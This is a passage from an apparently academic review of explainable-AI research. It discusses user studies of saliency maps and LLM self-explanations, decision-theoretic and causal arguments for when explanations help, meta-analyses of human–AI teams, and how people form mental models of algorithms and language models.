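*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that had a baseline without explanations, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find different effects under different conditions. They don't measure how large the effects were, and a benefit in one condition counts as much as a benefit in all of them. Müller also set no minimum standard of quality for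 the studies, and only about half of the 68 reported statistical tests.

In the review, how much maps helped depended heavily on the task and surprisingly little on the method that produced the map. Maps helped most consistently when people had to detect that an AI relied on something it shouldn't, such as the background. They also helped people learn how an AI distinguishes classes that look similar to a layperson, but did not help them understand why it confuses two such classes. Researchers can ask people to predict the AI's output in all three situations, as Colin and colleagues did with wolves, leaves and foxes, so a single figure for how well maps support prediction would mean little. Like Colin and colleagues, Müller argues that a map helps only when people need to know where the AI found its evidence.

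Maps were much less helpful when people had to judge the image themselves, for example by naming a bird or diagnosing a disease. Some apparent successes had weak baselines. In one study, the answers had labels such as "class 1" and "class 2", so the maps were the only clue, and the researchers compared people's accuracy with random guessing. The clearest benefit was in teaching, where people who trained with maps were later better at telling similar categories apart.

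Maps mostly helped people judge the AI when its output was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the AI was right. One medical study found that maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. An engineer's success in using a map to check a scanner's software would therefore be a poor guide to how well a doctor using the scanner would do with the same map.

### Self-explanations

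Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test on the self-explanations of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They collected GPT-4's answers and explanations for 50 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Some explanations came before the answer and others after it. Each question also had seven altered versions, each made in a different way.

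The participants were 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most used language models frequently. They saw the original question, a "robot's" answer to it and one of the altered questions. They predicted the robot's answer to the altered question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase they also saw the robot's explanation of its original answer. The instructions stressed that they should predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

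For example, the robot was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered no, explaining that Oscars have a different shape and purpose, and that the game would probably damage them. Would it still say no if someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins? A reader could predict either answer, because the modification changes the Oscars' shape but not their purpose.

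Hong and Roth evaluated 100 altered questions of each type:

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new question | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| An assumption is reversed (the Oscars now fit) | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
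| Background facts are added | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| A key term is replaced ("car" by "sports car") | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| A word of degree is replaced ("all" by "some") | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| Overall | 0.614 | 0.634 | +0.020 |

With the explanations, people made 2 more correct predictions per 100. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, on a scale where 4 means "confident" and 5 means "very confident". They were still wrong more than a third of the time, and on two types of question they did worse than a coin toss both with and without the explanation.

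Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they contained a general criterion people could apply to the altered question. They added little when the altered question was nearly the same as the original, because most people already expected the same answer. They also didn't help when the change involved something they didn't mention. One person noted that the robot's answer held only "if all conditions align", and had no idea what it would say once a condition changed.

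Sometimes a persuasive detail led participants to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In Hong and Roth's example, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a participant concluded that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was plausible, but it didn't determine the robot's answer.

Hong and Roth state in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. The claim about people is hard to accept, because their accuracy fell for one type of question and stayed the same for another, and Hong and Roth report no significance test for the overall gain. If we treat the 700 predictions in each phase as independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 2 or 3 points. The larger gains come from language models that took the place of the participants.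 These models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, so an explanation could raise their scores just by leading them to answer more often. Elsewhere, Hong and Roth more accurately describe the human improvements as "modest and uneven".

A true gain of 5 points in accuracy would fit the data about as well as no gain, so the study doesn't prove that self-explanations are useless either. The rise in confidence is far larger, though some of it may have come from seeing the questions a second time, or from the instructions, which encouraged people to refer to the explanation. Even so, anyone who shows customers such explanations should worry that they may make people much more confident but hardly more accurate.

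### Satisfaction, understanding and trust

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation, which is easier than testing them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree, for example, that the explanation is satisfying, that it seems complete, or that they now know how the system works. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combined eight such items with a questionnaire about trust and distrust in automation.

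Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. To check their scale, they asked eight students and junior researchers to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Explanations by experts scored 42.75 on average, and deliberately bad ones, which were thin and contained errors, scored 30.00. The scale apparently distinguishes careful explanations from careless ones, although the result was only marginally significant. The raters did not have to predict anything, however. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, and they recommend measuring satisfaction, mental models, trust and performance separately.

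Hase and Bansal found little evidence that people predict a system better when they rate its explanations highly. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanation was among the best rated, yet it produced no clear gain in accuracy. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heat maps were completely faithful. Müller adds that people can even rate one kind of explanation higher but perform better with another.

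People rating an explanation can see whether it is clear and detailed and whether it agrees with their own opinion, but they can't see what the AI would do in another case. That is why our applicant could be quite satisfied with a plausible but unfaithful remark about her income.

Ratings may be more accurate when people can notice a failure themselves. *SimXAI* (2026) tested an addition to a chatbot that answers questions about a model's predictions. Over 30 sessions, participants gave 227 correct answers with the addition and 138 without it, and 80% preferred the version with the addition. They could probably tell when the chatbot had misunderstood a question, because they were left without a usable answer.

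Trust is harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it. People's reported trust may also differ from how they act. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people with the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, but followed its predictions no more closely. The second experiment didn't find a difference in confidence.

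Prediction tests can overestimate understanding too. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it had used.

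## Why does the value of an explanation depend on its reader?

An experienced loan officer and a trainee can learn different amounts from the same importance chart. User studies usually report an average over all participants, which can hide such differences. Two formal arguments, one from decision theory and one based on causal diagrams, show why the reader matters. Broadly, an explanation of a single prediction can't improve the decision of someone who already knows everything relevant, or of someone who knows nothing about the task.

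### The ideal reader

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They describe a decision task by its actions, its states, the score for each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. At our bank, an officer can lend or refuse. The state, which she can't observe, is whether the applicant would repay. Suppose she scores 1 if she lends and the applicant repays, 0 if she lends and the applicant defaults, and 0.5 if she refuses. The prior probability that an applicant would repay is 55%.

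Whatever the officer sees before she acts is her signal. Here it consists of the applicant's file, the model's prediction and an explanation. To keep the example small, suppose the file records only whether the applicant has a job and a car, and that the four possible files are equally common:

| File | Share who would repay | Model's prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and car | 90% | Approve | Has a job |
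| Job only | 70% | Approve | Has a job |
| Car only | 40% | Approve | Has a car |
| Neither | 20% | Refuse | Has no job |

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal agent who knows this whole table, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Its average score is called the rational benchmark:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

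Here V is the signal, v is one value of it that the agent might see, s is the state, a is the action and u is the score. The agent picks the best action for each v, and we then average the scores, weighting each case by how often it occurs.

Without a signal, the agent lends to everyone because that scores 0.55, while refusing everyone would score 0.50. With the file, it lends to the two groups with jobs, scoring 0.90 and 0.70, and refuses the other two, scoring 0.50 on each. Its average score is then 0.65.

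Now we give the agent the prediction and the explanation as well. For an applicant with only a car, it sees "approve" and "has a car". But everyone with that file gets the same prediction and the same explanation, so the chance of repayment is still 40%. The agent still refuses, and its average is still 0.65. This is an instance of Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1:

R(file, prediction, explanation) = R(file, prediction)

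The proposition holds for any explanation that a program computes from the input and the prediction. The proof uses the concept of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody who has the second could produce the first without learning anything more about the state, as when somebody makes a smudged photocopy of a file. According to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, a garbled signal never allows better decisions than the original, whatever the decision is about. Somebody with the file and the prediction could run the explanation method to get the explanation as well, and somebody with all three could discard the explanation. Each signal is therefore a garbling of the other, so their benchmarks are equal. This also holds for explanation methods that involve random sampling, because random noise contains no information about the applicant.

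By the same reasoning, an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs doesn't need the prediction either.

But explanations can help an officer who is too busy to open the files. If she sees only the predictions, her best policy is to follow them, which scores 0.625. If she also sees the explanations, and knows that applicants whom the model approves for having a car usually default, she can refuse those applicants and score 0.65. The explanation helps her only because she wasn't using the file. In general, an explanation of this kind can improve decisions only by making up for some limitation of the reader.

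Guo and colleagues describe several such limits. A misinformed agent perceives only a blurred version of the input, and an explanation helps if it is easier to use than the input. A misoptimising agent has accurate beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action, and an explanation may help it judge whether the prediction is right. An uninformed agent does not know how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. An explanation can help this agent only if it directly contains information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

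Everyone has limits, so the proposition still allows many explanations to be useful. But designers have little reason to expect an explanation to help if they can't say which limit it is meant to overcome.

### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value of explanation is the ideal agent's score with the input minus its score without a signal. At the bank it is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. It doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage because researchers can rule out unsuitable tasks before recruiting participants. If the repayment rate were 80% whatever an applicant's file contained, the value would be zero and no explanation of the file could improve lending.

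Guo and colleagues' main example is a physician who decides whether to order a biopsy. The physician scores 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient without it, and 0.5 for not ordering one. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score that the ideal agent gets without a signal. They also calculate that if the agent sees only an explanation, it does better with a similar past case than with feature scores from LIME or SHAP, but no explanation comes close to the value of the patient's own data.

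The human-complementary value is the part of this potential that people don't already use. Researchers record the decisions people make without the explanation, then calculate the best score the ideal agent could get from those decisions alone, and subtract that score from the agent's score with the input. If the bank's officers simply follow the model, the human-complementary value is 0.65 − 0.625 = 0.025.

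In the medical example, this value was also about 0.12, so the decisions alone contained hardly any of the useful information. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying simple rules to radiology reports, rather than collecting them from physicians, so the result doesn't show that physicians get almost nothing out of an X-ray.

The behavioural value, which experiments measure, is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. Suppose half of the officers, after seeing explanations, start refusing applicants whom the model approves for having a car. The average score rises from 0.625 to 0.6375, so the behavioural value is 0.0125, half of the available gain of 0.025. The behavioural value is negative if explanations mislead people into scoring lower.

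Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people used an AI's predictions to help them judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

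Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to what people could already do. Participants were bad at spotting deception, so they had left a lot of information unused. They were good at recognising positive reviews, and most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond their own judgements. Guo and colleagues say the framework would have predicted this failure, which is plausible, but they made that claim after seeing the results.

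One result from the hotel reviews is awkward for this account. Heat maps that highlighted random words, and so didn't identify the ones that matter, raised accuracy by 7 points, more than two thirds of the gain from real heat maps. Perhaps the highlighting made people read more carefully, or made them more willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. The framework is compatible with either, because it sets a limit on how much an explanation could help but doesn't predict what a reader will do with it.

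### The reader who knows nothing about the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, ask what an explanation can teach somebody who has no relevant knowledge. They distinguish three things that a reader might understand:

- The task boundary is the correct answer for every input, such as which applicants would repay.
- The model boundary is the model's output for every input, such as which applicants it would approve.
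- Model error is the set of inputs on which the two differ, such as the applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers with user studies and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned at least one of these. For example, forward simulation tests understanding of the model boundary, while the accuracy of people's final decisions tests understanding of the task boundary. Readers also need different things. A loan officer mainly wants to know who would repay, but a rejected applicant may care more about what the model would accept and whether it has made a mistake she can appeal.

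Chen and colleagues then draw diagrams in which arrows represent influences on a person's beliefs. Before an officer sees the model's prediction, her guess about it may depend on the file, her intuitions about lending and whether she herself would lend. They use an operator called "show" to represent the bank showing her the prediction. It sets her belief about the model's output to the actual output and removes the other arrows into that belief. The operator resembles "do" in the theory of causation, which represents forcing a variable to take a certain value, but "show" can also add arrows.

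In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as recognising everyday objects, people already know the right answer. They can tell whether a prediction is wrong as soon as they see it, so an explanation of it adds nothing. In discovery tasks, such as lending or detecting deceptive reviews, people don't fully know the right answer.

They prove two theorems. If the prediction is hidden, an explanation can improve people's understanding of the model boundary, because the explanation comes from the model. If the prediction is visible, an explanation that comes only from the model can't improve their understanding of the task boundary or of model error, unless they have intuitions about the task. The proof assumes that the model has already given its best answer, so its prediction already reflects any information it had about whether our applicant would repay. So in a discovery task,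 people without intuitions can't do better with an AI than the AI does alone.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that a model has labelled "sports". The alien learns that the model associates "basketball" with "sports". But the word is just a string of bits to the alien, so it can't judge whether the association makes sense.

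A human can check an explanation in ways that the alien can't, by asking whether a feature is relevant and whether it works in the right direction. An officer would suspect a mistake if the bank's model refused somebody because of the first letter of her surname, or if it counted a higher income against her. Explanations can also give people new intuitions. In one set of deceptive hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception, which seems odd at first. But people who invent a stay in Chicago are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood, and a reader who works this out learns something about deception as well as about the model.

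The alien resembles Guo and colleagues' uninformed agent. An explanation doesn't help the ideal agent, which has already used all the information, or the alien, which can't connect the information to the task. It can improve the decisions of people in between, who know something relevant but wouldn't have applied it on their own.

### An experiment on intuitions

Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions in an online experiment with 242 people. The researchers made up the AI's outputs (a "Wizard-of-Oz" design). Participants saw eight profiles, each giving a person's age and education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw the AI's prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered most. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so that intuitions about income were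 of little use.

People who saw the anonymous features agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely on an AI more when they lack intuitions.

To see what happened in the group with real names, we can look at the 70 participants who said beforehand that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income. Every profile described either a young person with a lot of education or an older person with little, so each prediction had to match one feature and contradict the other:

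| Feature that the prediction matched | Feature highlighted | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Education | 90.7% |
| Education | Age | 83.6% |
| Age | Age | 25.0% |
| Age | Education | 22.1% |

Only the comparison between the top two rows isolates the effect of the explanations, because the predictions were the same and only the highlighted feature differed. Agreement was 7 points lower when the highlight clashed with people's intuitions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the much larger gap between the top and bottom halves of the table could have appeared even if everyone had ignored the explanations, because people would have disagreed with those predictions anyway.

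The table also weakens the conclusion about reliance. Half of the predictions contradicted what these people believed about income, which kept their overall agreement near 50%. If every prediction had matched education, the group with real names would probably have agreed with the AI more often than the anonymous group did.

Finally, the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and readers may agree more even if they understand less. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. A direct test would have to use real cases with known answers and check whether people without intuitions are no more accurate with explanations than with the prediction alone.

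### What the arguments assume

Guo and colleagues' ideal agent knows the joint distribution, meaning how often every combination of input, prediction, explanation and outcome occurs. Real officers have to build up a rough version of the table above from experience. An officer who reasons well from too little data is not irrational, so it is misleading to say, as Guo and colleagues do, that offering people explanations "assumes irrationality".

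Chen and colleagues mostly treat a reader's intuitions as fixed. If the bank later told the alien which applicants had repaid, the alien could notice that those approved for having a car often default, without knowing what a car is. Chen and colleagues could count this as a newly acquired intuition, because their definition includes any knowledge relevant to the task. That breadth makes the second theorem more secure but less surprising.

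That theorem also seems to have a gap, because an approval or refusal doesn't show how close the decision was. If our 22-year-old applicant's refusal score had been 0.51, just over the bank's limit, instead of 0.90, a reader who knew that models make more mistakes in close cases could have inferred that an error was more likely, without knowing anything about loans. But the reader still couldn't make more accurate decisions than the model, because without other information, they should follow a refusal that is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

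People may also know things that the model doesn't. Suppose our applicant tells the officer that she starts a job on Monday. Proposition 1 still holds as long as the ideal agent knows this too. But if the bank calculates the benchmark only from its files, the benchmark will be too low, and the bank may wrongly conclude that its officers can't do any better. To check for this, Guo and colleagues propose giving the ideal agent people's own decisions alongside the model's inputs. If its score rises, people must know something that the inputs don't contain, and the higher score becomes the new benchmark. An explanation can be particularly useful here, because the officer can see from "has no job" that the model relied on a fact that will soon be out of date.

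The benchmark is harder to calculate for images and text. Almost every X-ray is unique, so an agent that memorised the data would appear to make perfect decisions. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and treat each group as a single input. But a person who sees the whole X-ray may then have more information than the ideal agent, so the benchmark is no longer a true upper limit. They therefore recommend showing participants the same grouped versions the agent receives. Participants in the two experiments they reanalysed had read the original reviews, so those benchmarks are only approximate.

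### Do explanations improve decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Of the effect sizes, 142 (38%) involved explanations. Guo and colleagues cite the meta-analysis for its finding of no significant improvement in people's decisions, but mistakenly describe it as covering 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations.

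An effect size here is the difference between two average performances, divided by how much performance typically varies between people. Values of about 0.2 count as small and 0.5 as medium. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people who used an AI with people working alone, and also with whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone:

| Comparison | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
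| Person with AI against person alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

People did better with an AI than on their own, but usually worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations.

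This is weak evidence that explanations are useless. The two columns combine experiments with different tasks and participants, whose results varied widely. The analysis recorded only whether there was an explanation, not what it contained or what its readers already knew. If explanations help some readers and mislead others, the average effect could easily be near zero.

How good people were at the task made a much bigger difference. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (effect size +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. In one experiment they describe, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together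 69%. This fits Chen and colleagues' emphasis on intuitions, although that experiment gave people descriptions of how accurate the AI was on similar cases, not explanations of single predictions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers to see whether people had been able to learn. Only 10 of the papers included conditions where participants were told the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of −0.31. With both, the estimate was +0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

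We would expect this if readers have to learn the joint distribution before they can use an explanation well. But the positive estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the result.

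A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. People gained more from working with an AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. They tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The advantage also appears only when people working with an AI are compared with people working alone, and an explanation can increase the gain over working alone just by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right.

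A November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separately measured how often people followed correct advice and how often they correctly overrode wrong advice. Explanations in words raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't significantly change the share of wrong advice that people correctly overrode, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. People's decisions therefore improved, but the paper warns that this isn't evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

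Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were written to persuade than when they saw only its prediction. About as many people outperformed it with neutral explanations as with the prediction alone.

Experts don't always benefit from explanations either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers 16 sets of conditions with explanations and 1,423 people, including expert dermatologists. The dermatologists were no more accurate with the AI's advice and an explanation than with the advice alone. A method that combined independent judgements by people and the AI raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that people need intuitions to benefit from an explanation. The dermatologists had intuitions about skin, but an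 explanation may still fail to evoke the right ones, or may only repeat what an expert has already noticed.

### Could enough user studies replace a theory?

One possible response is to give up on theory and run more experiments, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard a trial on the real task as the best test of an explanation. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed a shared database of experiments that machine learning could use to predict which combinations of people and AI work well, and their 2026 analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. With enough results, a bank could look up how officers like its own had performed with similar explanations.

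Chen and colleagues reply that findings such as "explanations improve human decisions" depend on the intuitions of the people in the experiment, and may not hold elsewhere. They want researchers to state and measure these intuitions instead of "repeating trial-and-error". In their own experiment, renaming two features changed how often people agreed with the AI by 16 percentage points. Researchers couldn't find this effect in a database unless it recorded whether the participants understood the features.

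The number of experiments would also become unmanageable. Five kinds of explanation, ten kinds of decision and four groups of readers, each with and without feedback, make 400 combinations, and new explanation methods would add more.

A failed experiment is also hard to interpret without a theory. If a chart doesn't improve lending decisions, the chart may be bad, the officers may have ignored it, or they may already have been doing as well as anyone could with those files. The bank should redesign the chart in the first case, train its officers in the second and do nothing in the third. A rational benchmark can at least identify the third case.

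Berger and colleagues' reanalysis is the best argument for theory. Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded 11 characteristics of each experiment, but not whether participants received feedback. Most of the experiments gave none, so more of the same kind would hardly have helped. Berger and colleagues looked for an effect of feedback because psychologists had long known that people need it to learn which information to rely on. They don't consider their result definitive, and they call for "theory-informed exploration" of how to design these experiments, including trials that vary the feedback.

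However, this argument favours theories that make specific predictions, and the two in this section make few. Guo and colleagues can calculate the most that officers could gain from the files, and Chen and colleagues can identify readers who won't gain anything. Neither theory gives the probability that a particular officer who sees "has no job" will conclude that the model refused the loan, which is the kind of prediction Yang and colleagues asked for. Calculating that would require knowing what the officer believed before she saw the explanation. Chen and colleagues took a small step towards this by asking people which feature mattered more and whether each went with higher income.

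## What do people bring to an explanation, and how do they misread it?

A loan officer already has some idea of how the bank's model works before anyone explains it to her. She may expect it to refuse the applicants she would refuse. People's default assumption that an AI will judge as they would is called belief projection, and Yang and colleagues measured it and used it as the starting point of their theory. People also guess an algorithm's rule from watching its output, and they infer what else it can do from a few of its answers. These expectations influence what people take from an explanation, and people can misread even a plainly worded one.

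### Guessing an algorithm's rule

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) proposes that people accurately predict an algorithm if and only if the concept behind it is available, compact and aligned. A concept is available if it readily comes to mind when people see what the algorithm does, compact if people can think of it as a single idea, and aligned if people would apply it in the same way as the algorithm.

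The criteria match three steps in forming a mental model. People have to notice what the algorithm responds to, combine what they noticed into a rule, and apply the rule to new cases. How easily people can do this doesn't depend on the amount of computation. A language model that moves posts about food to the top of a feed performs billions of calculations, but its results are much easier to predict than those of a short program that ranks posts by their commas.

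To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States and wrote 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter. Five of them show how the criteria work:

| The algorithm ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity, as rated by a deep-learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
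| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant studied a feed that one of the algorithms had ranked, but did not see a description of its rule. The feed showed posts from the top eighth of the ranking, followed by posts from the bottom eighth. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They had 10 practice pairs with feedback and 30 test pairs without it.

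People predicted 85% of the test pairs correctly for algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest score for an algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the highest for one that failed any of them was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the criteria made no significant difference.

Participants also described the rule they had used. Those whose description matched the algorithm completely were right 97.5% of the time, and those whose description was completely wrong were right 55% of the time. Participants evidently found it harder to think of the rule than to apply it. They mostly thought of familiar factors. When the algorithm ignored likes, views, replies and retweets, 44% of participants still thought it used such figures.

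Some participants kept a failing theory by adding factors to it. One started with a theory based on time of posting, got several practice pairs wrong, and ended up with one that combined time, replies, retweets and likes. Few participants with such theories specified how the factors combined, so almost no ranking could have proved their theories wrong.

### Does the "if and only if" hold?

The "if" is partly true by definition. If an officer thinks of the right concept, can keep it in mind, and applies it to every file exactly as the bank's model does, she will necessarily predict the model's decisions correctly. The theory becomes informative only if researchers can tell in advance which algorithms will meet the criteria.

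Popowski and colleagues judged the algorithms themselves, answering yes or no for each criterion and giving a short argument for each algorithm. They concede that real algorithms lie on a spectrum with no clear dividing line, and suggest measuring availability by asking people to list plausible rules after they have seen a feed. They also chose algorithms that clearly met or clearly failed each criterion, and call some of them quite contrived. One ranked popular posts by good writing and unpopular posts by bad writing. The gap between 61.6% and 79.6% may therefore be wide partly because there were no borderline cases.

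The "only if" is too strong. The theory sets no threshold for accurate prediction, and people scored slightly above 60% on two algorithms that failed a criterion, the noisy count of likes and a ranking by how much a post mentioned time. With roughly 1,500 predictions for each, this is unlikely to be luck. Some individuals did far better. One participant, whose algorithm used the formula with likes, retweets and views, put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time. Two others got nearly perfect scores on the pronoun algorithm by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Their rules had nothing to do with pronouns but happened to agree with the algorithm on the posts in the study, and would probably have been less accurate on other posts.

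Such coincidences also helped people with the algorithms that met all the criteria. One of these ranked posts by the quality of their writing, and anyone who put the less toxic post first would have agreed with it on 85% of pairs. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched their algorithm well or completely. Of these, 125 were among the 250 or so whose algorithm met all three criteria, so about half of that group failed to describe their algorithm well. (Popowski and colleagues report that 61% succeeded, which doesn't fit their own counts.) The criteria are a good guide to which algorithms people will predict well, at least among feeds of political posts, but a weaker guide to which ones they understand.

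The theory suggests that an explanation could give people the concept they need to understand an algorithm. Participants in the experiment received no explanation. If someone had told them that their feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns, they would have had the concept at once and could have started counting pronouns. Naming the factors an algorithm uses helps less if it combines them in a way that nobody can think of as one idea, or if its standard for what counts as, say, toxic differs from the reader's.

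### From one answer to the next

With language models, people often want to know whether an answer will be right, and they judge this from answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalization function and write its result as:

b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief that the model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′.

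They illustrate its importance with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model answers more questions correctly, but somebody who has seen it solve a multivariable calculus problem might trust it with all of mathematics, and get a larger share of wrong answers than a person who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

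Vafa and colleagues studied real generalisations using questions from 79 tasks in mathematics, law, literature and other subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would, and collected 18,972 examples in all.

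People's revisions were fairly predictable. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the researchers trained on the survey responses. Given a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and a pair that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A predictor that used only whether the earlier answer was correct was right 60% of the time, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task was right 69% of the time.

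The 81% figure probably overstates how well BERT does. The researchers drew the test pairs from the 1% that their program rated most likely to change beliefs and the 1% it rated least likely, and borderline pairs are presumably harder. The figure also covers only whether a belief changed, not by how much or in which direction.

By BERT's estimates, people revise their beliefs about a model more often after it gives a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). This is sometimes sensible. If a model can name a colour, we learn little about whether it knows chemistry, but if it can't, we have reason to doubt that it does.

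Other generalisations fail because language models don't have the same pattern of abilities as people. For example, Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. This made people more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, but it failed to pick the one about a stabbing over the one about a father taking away his son's games.

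Vafa and colleagues also compared eight language models by how well people's expectations matched each model's performance. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, ranks first if right and wrong answers count equally, but last if users rely on a model only when they are at least 99% sure of it. In that case it scores 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

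That is plausible, but this comparison hardly supports it. At the 99% level, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions that a model gets wrong, so the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca amounts to one or two percentage points of confidence. The gap was measured on 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates instead of people's actual beliefs, and could easily be due to chance. The ranking is also out of date, since far more capable models have replaced all eight, though the method of measuring people's expectations is still current.

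### Reading importance from coloured words

An explanation could correct such expectations if people read it as its designers intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, using heat maps in which a deeper red means that a word had more influence on the model's output.

Fifty crowdworkers read 150 short sentences from online reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one particular word in each sentence had been to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. The word's colour was meant to show its importance, so they only had to read the rating off the colour. But the colours were random, which let the researchers separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word.

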